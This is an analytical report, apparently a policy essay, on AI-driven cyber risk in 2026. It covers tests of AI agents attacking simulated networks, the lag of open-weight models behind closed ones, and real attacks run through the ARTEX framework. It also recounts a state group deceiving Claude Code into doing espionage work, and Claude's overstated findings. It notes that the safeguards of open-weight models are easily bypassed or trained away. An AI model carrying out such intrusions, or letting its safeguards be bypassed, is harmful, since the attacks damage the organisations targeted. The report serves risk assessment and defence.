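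Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack that began at 6 pm on a Friday would typically be over by 9:30 on Saturday morning. Staff monitoring overnight could interrupt it, but an organisation that reads its alerts on Monday would be too late. The NCSC therefore asks organisations to monitor continuously and to update internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. It also says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

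### From one network to many

None of these tests measures systemic harm. Each range represents one organisation, and a successful run ends when the model reaches its objective. Nobody then measures how much damage the model could do or how long recovery would take, although the cost in 2017 depended heavily on both.

To turn one intrusion into many, an attacker needs a method that works on other networks. A route through one company's network may depend on how that company set up its machines and may be useless elsewhere, while a flaw in shared software isn't limited in this way. Cyber ranges don't distinguish between these two kinds of attack. The exploit-writing tests in Epoch AI's review come closer to measuring the ability a worm would require, since they use real flaws in widely used software. However, they give the model a description of the flaw, and many score only single steps of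 what an elite exploit has to do all at once.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much slower than a worm, typically taking about twice as long to work through one small network as WannaCry took to spread around the world. An agent that works through each network separately is more like a skilled human intruder than a worm, and is unlikely to cause such rapid spread.

An attacker could instead run many agents at once. At the median cost per run on Zero Energy, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. KBY Technologies reasonably concludes that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. If hundreds of such attacks succeeded within days of one another, there could be too few specialists to help all the victims recover. This seems the most direct way for the ability tested on Zero Energy to become a systemic problem.

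Multiplying a 100% success rate on Zero Energy by 1,000 companies would badly overstate the number of victims. An attack on that scale depends on conditions that AISI did not test. The attacker would need a first foothold in each organisation and a model without working safeguards, and the agents would have to succeed against defenders who respond. The attacks would also not be independent, because the first victims could warn others once they understood what had happened, and developers could fix any flaw that the agents were using.

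Martin reported that by September 2026, five months after AISI said Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is only weak evidence that test results are a poor guide to real-world attacks, because attackers may not have had the ability that AISI was measuring. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra.

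## Tests of models that anyone can download

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the case for restriction depends heavily on how soon such models match closed ones like GPT-6.2 Astra. Most estimates since July 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Models only a few months apart can still differ greatly in what they can do.

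### How testers work out a lag in months

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models it had tested earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. AISI matched each open-weight model to a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Including results from simulated networks, AISI estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

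V4-Pro's lag behind closed models depends on which closed model is considered similar to it. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, placed it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. That would put the lag between five and about eight months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the model's chance of solving the task is

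1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a cyber score similar to Opus 4.6's, so this method also gives an estimated lag of about four months. But a single score can't show that a model is good at one part of hacking and poor at another, and the open-weight models were uneven in this way.

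A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability. In early 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task closed models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. In April, the best closed models improved by more than this trend predicted. GLM-5.2 came out only two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but CAISI scored it at 21% on a test of exploit writing, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

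### Why the lag was longer on whole networks

On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, which is outside AISI's headline range.

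Small weaknesses add up over a long attack, but AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they lost track of a long plan. Tests by the company Irregular suggest that losing track is a large part of the reason. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 was strongest on short, self-contained tasks. It often got through the early stages of longer scenarios but completed none. Clark suspects more generally that open-weight models can look strong on tests but cope less well with unfamiliar problems.

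AISI considers the result from simulated networks weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. If reliability is the main obstacle, small improvements could quickly shorten this lag.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, though, so the saving is clearer on short tasks that both models being compared always solved. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices matter most for tasks that a model can already do and an attacker wants to repeat many times.

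### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. AISI and CAISI tested it together on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into an exploit, earning partial credit for progress. The best result is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

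| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |

By these measures Kimi K3 was far behind. The step counts probably understate the gap on The Last Ones because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 may well have done less than half the work.

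Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it network access. This conclusion is consistent with Kimi K3 being far behind the best models available, because the averages compare it with those models, while the conclusion about weak networks compares it with a target that doesn't get harder as closed models improve.

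One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who makes 20 separate attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success. Nobody was monitoring The Last Ones, though, and in a real company the failed attempts might alert somebody.

The two tests also bear on different kinds of systemic risk. Exploit writing matters most for destructive worms, and Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution in the exploit-writing test. Its result on The Last Ones is more relevant to the risk of many separate break-ins at poorly protected organisations.

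The assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, because the model's hosting limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run. They also averaged the scores of the leading US models without naming the models, so the difference between that average and Kimi K3's score is hard to convert into months.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage scenarios. No publicly tested model had completed any of them at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026, which suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly half a year. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 did not produce a confirmed result in Irregular's open-ended search for flaws in real software.

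### Whether the tests understate open-weight models

Some security researchers think the official estimate of the lag is too long. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, came out only about two months after Opus 4.6 and did better. The details of the flaws were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on them. However, the newest closed models of April 2026, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM-5.1.

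Lebovic's sample of ten flaws is small, and finding and exploiting one flaw is closer to AISI's short tasks than to an attack on a whole network. The result is therefore better evidence of a short lag on narrow work than of a short lag overall. The same is true of tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry, which found GLM-5.2 competitive with leading models at detecting vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (eWeek, 2026) notes that these results don't show that GLM-5.2 can match Mythos at writing exploits.

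AISI accepts part of the criticism, saying that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of each one. Its token limits may matter too, because it gave every model the same number of tokens, which puts a model that reasons at greater length at a disadvantage. An attacker would care more about cost than token count, and the price of one attempt with Opus buys about 70 times as many tokens from V4-Pro. But extra tokens don't help a model that is stuck on a step it can't do.

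Some tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Clark thinks Moonshot may have done this with Kimi K3. This concern applies more to developers' own scores on public tests than to results from AISI's simulated networks.

The more serious limitation in July was that the lag might not hold in future, because GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from February, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would make the same jump. The Decoder suggested a reason why they might not. US officials had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit writing.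 This would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on ExploitBench, but nobody has confirmed it.

### The newer models

A model can also acquire cyber skill without distillation, even if Kimi K3 acquired it that way. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2. The training included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. The closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those of AISI and CAISI, which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 more credible. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 led both closed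 models by less than one percentage point, too little to show that it was better.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits by itself, as is Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous. Other testers also found a clear improvement, however. Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat because Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution,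 but Kimi K3 is an older model with a much lower score.

The newest result concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and whose weights it published in November, after filtering the training data to reduce the model's hacking ability. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three networks with stronger protection than earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

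- One network had up-to-date antivirus software and other standard protections, and the models started inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10.
- In a harder version, the models started outside, with only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished.
- On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, both models failed all 12 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its own.

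With so few attempts, the test could have missed a modest difference between the two models, so it can't show which is better. AISI did not test exploit writing this time. The networks again had no security team, and AISI had built a route through the first two for the models to find. Still, those two had been set up to follow at least some standard security advice, while the July conclusion about Kimi K3 covered only weakly defended networks.

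Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeded 3 times in 10 on the first network would spend about $140 per success there, and about $420 per success on the harder network.

The table sets the main estimates of the lag side by side.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
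| GLM-5.2 | AISI | short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | combined cyber score | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | new simulated networks | about 4.5 months |

The Epoch AI estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview in exploit writing. Both could be right, since an index averages over many skills and Z.ai trained the model heavily on some of them. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is measured to its release in October, and would be about five months if measured to the publication of its weights.

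AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. So, on simulated networks at least, an open-weight model had taken about the usual time to catch up with a closed model that came after the April jump.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. OpenAI released that model in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put the date between March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a few models and assumes that the leading open-weight developers will keep publishing their weights. The NCSC's forecast allows for a longer lag, since even a lag of a year would put the date within 2027.

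### Why safeguards do not last

Trained refusals are the only protection that comes with a downloaded model's weights, and further training can often reverse them. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards work well against ordinary requests.

The safeguards on these models have often been weak even before anyone tried to remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. Refusing such tasks is difficult partly because security testers need help with the same work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in most simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Faisal, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so AISI did not have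 to bypass any safeguards. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people would change or use the model after release.

AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure everything those models could do, but tested the Kimi models much as the public gets them. An ordinary customer can't get the tested version of Mythos 5, while anyone with enough hardware can use Kimi K3.1 Pro at its full tested ability. Attackers without special access may therefore already find Kimi K3.1 Pro more useful than a better closed model. The open-weight models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders no extra time against attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards.

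### Who can run the largest models

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but running them takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of these for each token it produces, and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion, which makes them faster and cheaper to run. But a machine normally has to keep all the parameters in memory, because the ones in use change from token to token.

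At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 753 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 about 2,800, while a typical laptop has 16 or 32. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which is about the same size as GLM-5.3, on rented data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 would need at least six and Kimi K3 about 20, not counting the extra memory the models use while running. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Compressing a model reduces the memory it needs, usually with some loss of quality, but even at half the size Kimi K3 would need about ten H200s.

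Hardware requirements keep most hobbyists from running the largest models on their own machines. They are a much smaller obstacle for a state or a well-funded criminal group, and others can rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can watch for misuse and close accounts, so attackers who use one lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to them. But the developer doesn't control which companies host its model or how carefully they check their customers.

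Hardware is even less of a barrier for smaller models. Lebovic also tested a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which can run on a laptop in compressed form. It beat Opus 4.6 in some of the ten scenarios, though Lebovic did not consider it a general substitute. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the test.

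## Recorded attacks that used AI agents

Controlled tests show what a model can do on a simulated network, but what attackers do with such models is harder to establish because attackers and victims both have reasons to keep quiet. The most detailed account of an attack by AI agents comes from a developer that discovered the attack on its own service.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

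People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic estimated that AI then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

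The 80 to 90% figure is the AI's share of the labour, and the attackers kept control of the most important decisions. The figure is also imprecise. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pace of requests, published no calculation, and did not say whether the human share includes the time spent building the software.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This was true of 2025 models, but newer ones may be more reliable. In AISI's tests of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in 12 out of 12 attempts with nobody checking its work.

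Outsiders could verify very little of the account, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders. Several security researchers complained about this at the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on social media that people were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest, and its report recommends Claude for cyber defence. But the report does not propose restricting open models, and the case is poor advertising for Claude, which the attackers deceived into helping them. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The main outline seems credible, but only Anthropic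 has the data behind the percentages.

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days. It could describe the campaign in such detail because the attackers used a closed model, which left Anthropic with a record of their activity. No developer has such a record when attackers run an open-weight model themselves, which is one reason the attacks of autumn 2026 are less well documented.

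### From no visible rise to "a marked rise"

Through the summer of 2026, official warnings were mostly about what might happen. One exception came in August, when US agencies warned of an "active threat" to water and other sectors. Starks (2026) reports in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial equipment. A model that writes a script for a person to use does much less than an agent that carries out the attack.

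On 22 September Martin reported that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of patches. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

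The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

The statements of 3 and 24 November can both be true, even though the later one dates the rise to a period when officials had not yet seen one. Investigators often need weeks to work out how an intruder got in, so they may not have understood attacks from September and October until November. The two statements also refer to different quantities. If AI-assisted attacks in a country rose from 5 to 50 a month, and attacks of all kinds had numbered 2,000 a month, AI-assisted attacks would have increased tenfold while the total rose by only about 2%.

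The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses behind the rise in attacks were new, although the surge in patches had led observers to expect attacks on newly discovered flaws. AI had made it easier to find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had left open for years, and an attacker doesn't need one of the most advanced models for that.

### ARTEX

Many of the autumn's attacks involved ARTEX, a framework that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. A developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, in which an organisation lets people attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX doesn't include an AI model, so the user has to connect one.

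According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Criminals and state-backed groups used it against organisations around the world in ten industries, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft had evidence of prominent Chinese state hacking groups among the users. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the code in October, but copies remained available.

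Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. The FBI cites a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 over almost six months. Some of these panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and attackers can hide theirs behind a firewall, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower than either count.

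### The known victims

The European Commission is the victim with the most detailed public account. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the Commission detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October. The attack disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission did not name the AI tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX.

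The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, as some NHS trusts did during WannaCry, so the attackers did not directly cause all the disruption. Most services were working again by 19 November, but the full extent of the damage was still unclear, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). This was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The attack was also the third cyber incident the Commission had disclosed that year, and officials had not linked the three.

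In South Korea, criminals using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to the FBI. Ordinary hackers have stolen data on far more people in single breaches.

The most relevant case for systemic risk involved ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service many organisations use. Attackers who compromise such a supplier may be able to reach all its customers. In the notice of 13 November, the FBI says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The version of the notice in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. If the attackers entered the accounts, this was one of the largest supplier attacks on record by number of customers, with more than the 800 to 1,500 affected in the 2021 Kaseya attack. If they only tried to sign in, the harm may have been small.

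The CIA, the FBI and the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed breaches within a few weeks. Greig lists these cases without attributing each one to AI. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) says that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams, have been linked to agentic offensive frameworks. Several technology outages in the same weeks were probably unrelated. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials blamed most of them on technical faults.

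### What the agencies found

Several governments published findings within about three weeks of one another. The table shows how little they said about numbers.

| Agency | Main finding | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | attacks in ten industries since August | not given |
| NCSC, 24 November | incidents in several sectors since September | "a marked rise" |
| Switzerland's cyber security centre, late November | first confirmed attacks in which an AI agent helped | not given, but in at least two sectors |
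| Italy's cyber security agency, late November | agents compromised many systems within hours | not given |
| CISA, 1 December | attacks on federal, state and local government and on critical infrastructure | "numerous" |
| FBI, 5 December | attacks on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since October | not given |

CISA made its statement in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. The Swiss and Italian findings come from Otto.

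The last notice in the table is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI in general, under an executive order from the Trump administration, so the title does not mean that attackers have an AI that surpasses human intelligence. The FBI calls ARTEX one example of "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. It named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests.

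Although the agencies gave few numbers, they largely agree on how the attacks differ from earlier ones.

The FBI and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both describe intrusions in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much more capable model than most attackers seem to use, typically took 15.4 hours on AISI's hardest simulated network. The real attacks were probably faster because the targets were easier and the agencies singled out some of the quickest cases.

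The NCSC says that the frameworks are cheap to run, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. A person might give up on an unpromising target after an hour, but an agent can keep trying at little extra cost. Agents therefore make it worthwhile to attack organisations that were previously too small or too much trouble.

CISA and the NCSC both say that attackers are using the same methods as before. The NCSC adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks produce a lot of activity that defenders can notice. One possible exception is a series of breaches at universities in Asia. According to Greig, Amazon reported that the Chinese hackers responsible had used another framework, Cairn, and had apparently found a zero-day with it. If this is correct, agents have begun to find new flaws during real attacks, and good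 patching would not have protected the victims.

According to ThreatRoundup, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Italy's agency describes agents that worked in parallel without human help once an attack had started. Both accounts can be true because a person can choose many targets and leave the agents to work through them.

It is less clear how much skill an attacker still needs. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. But Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run the free frameworks and some were looking for tutors. He expects a bigger change if somebody sells the frameworks as a ready-made service, as happened with ransomware. Gray's description suggests that in late 2026 the frameworks mainly helped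 people who already had some skill.

### Which models the attackers used

Restricting public models could reduce these attacks only if the attackers depend on such models. The FBI has some evidence that they do. Analysts examined ARTEX systems controlled by attackers and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's relatively cheap Flash models accounting for most of the use. The FBI attributes this to the models' price, ability and weak safeguards. ARTEX also works with closed models such as Claude and GPT.

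The NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as sources of supply, but does not say how much each contributed. The resellers sell access to models without the developer's permission. If many attackers used the resellers to reach closed models, restricting open weights would have affected only part of the problem.

Even when investigators know that attackers used a model with public weights, they may not know whether it mattered that the weights were public. Attackers who did not run the model themselves relied on a hosting company, which could in principle have cut them off. None of the agencies says how many attackers did this, and for most victims, including the European Commission, nobody has said publicly which model the attackers used.

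The attackers' preference for cheap models also suggests that these attacks did not depend on the latest advances. Limiting future releases would not remove the models the attackers already have, though it might keep them from getting better ones.

### How many attacks AI caused

The number of attacks that used AI can be larger than the number that happened because of AI. Greig reports that response firms, which help victims recover, told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. If one firm handled 100 breaches in a month last year and 150 in the same month this year, 120 of which involved AI, then at most 50 of those 120 would be extra attacks. The other 70 would have happened anyway, although AI may have made them faster or more harmful. Some of the 50 might also have happened without AI, since the number of attacks changes from year to year.

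Nobody has published an estimate of this kind for the autumn. The available data also have biases that pull in different directions.

Many victims don't report attacks, or report them late. The European Commission confirmed its incident four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had reported it. Regnier said that publicising defensive measures could have undermined them. Public counts are therefore too low, especially for quiet spying, because ransomware victims can't hide for long that their systems are down.

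Investigators usually have to infer that AI was involved from very fast bursts of activity, rapid changes after failed attempts, and traces left by a known framework. Some fast attacks may be wrongly attributed to AI, because people have used automated hacking tools for decades. A careful attacker can also hide an agent's involvement by slowing it down or removing the traces. Many more people looked for signs of ARTEX after the FBI's first notice, which would have increased the number of cases found even if the number of attacks had stayed constant.

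Commercial interests probably push the estimates up. Response firms and security companies sell more when customers are worried, and most of the detailed reporting on ARTEX comes from them. Government agencies have less to gain, although they also want organisations to take their advice. The strongest evidence for a real increase is that the American, British, Swiss, Italian and Canadian governments all reported such attacks within a few weeks. But the agencies share information and read the same company reports, so their findings are not fully independent.

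There is no estimate of total damage. For the 2017 worms, researchers could start from the losses that listed companies disclosed. The most detailed accounts from autumn 2026 describe stolen data, disrupted services and intruders inside networks, but do not give the financial losses. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks known to the NCSC caused downtime, while others left attackers with a foothold for later use. The second group may therefore cause more harm later.

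### No confirmed AI-run worm

The official accounts of autumn 2026 do not report a worm run by AI. The closest case is in the Italian agency's account, in which agents broke into one machine, used it to reach others that were not directly connected to the internet, and sometimes wrote new malicious code during the attack. But software controlled by the attackers directed the agents as they moved through the network. A worm needs no such direction, so it can keep spreading after its author loses control of it or is arrested.

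This difference affects how far an attack can spread. Unlike the attackers behind WannaCry, attackers who use agents pay for the model's work on every target and lose the agents if somebody shuts down the system that runs them.

Official accounts describe no AI-run worm. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has released a fast, destructive one on a large scale, because it would be hard to miss. WannaCry and NotPetya were world news within a day. It is weak evidence about worms that spread slowly and do no visible damage, since these might go unnoticed for months. It also doesn't show whether attackers lack the ability to make an AI-run worm or the wish to make one.

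### How close this came to systemic harm

Most of the recorded attacks were separate intrusions by different groups, usually through weaknesses particular to each victim. They were not systemic, because they neither shared a cause nor spread between victims. European Commission staff waited for reimbursements, but there is no sign that the failure spread to other institutions. None of the agencies describes a single flaw disabling many organisations at once, as one did in 2017. The ConnectWise compromise could have spread through dependence on a shared supplier, but the FBI's two versions do not establish whether it did.

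The autumn provides more evidence for overwhelmed recovery than for any other route to systemic harm. Guy Segal of Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, realised that the firm had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Sygnia was already dealing with an American ransomware victim, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that people in the industry call the period "Black October", and that even ransomware gangs had more work than they could handle. If so, the gangs' own shortage of people may have limited the harm.

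At least one firm has now reported reaching its limit and turning clients away, which is what a shortage of responders would look like in its early stages. In 2022, the idea that responders could run out rested mainly on one practitioner's opinion. The firm's report is more believable because turning clients away loses it income, although the report is also a way to advertise demand.

The shortage was not universal. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, found that some firms were struggling to keep up but that others disagreed, so a victim that one firm turned away may have found help elsewhere the same day. No public figures show how many victims had to wait, how long they waited or how much longer their systems stayed down as a result. Without those figures, the autumn of 2026 is best described as a period of unusually many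 separate attacks that strained part of the recovery system. The attacks do show that attackers are willing to use cheap AI models against many organisations, which was only a prediction a year earlier.

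## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Network defenders can use the same kinds of AI model as attackers. If AI sped up attack and defence equally, the risk might stay about the same. But removing a flaw from the world's computers takes several steps, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

### Find, fix, install

Suppose a flaw in an accounting program lets outsiders read customers' records. A researcher finds it and tells the company that makes the program. The company's programmers change the code, check that everything still works and publish an update. That work happens once, but each of the perhaps 50,000 businesses that use the program then has to test the update, choose a time when a restart will do little harm, and install it.

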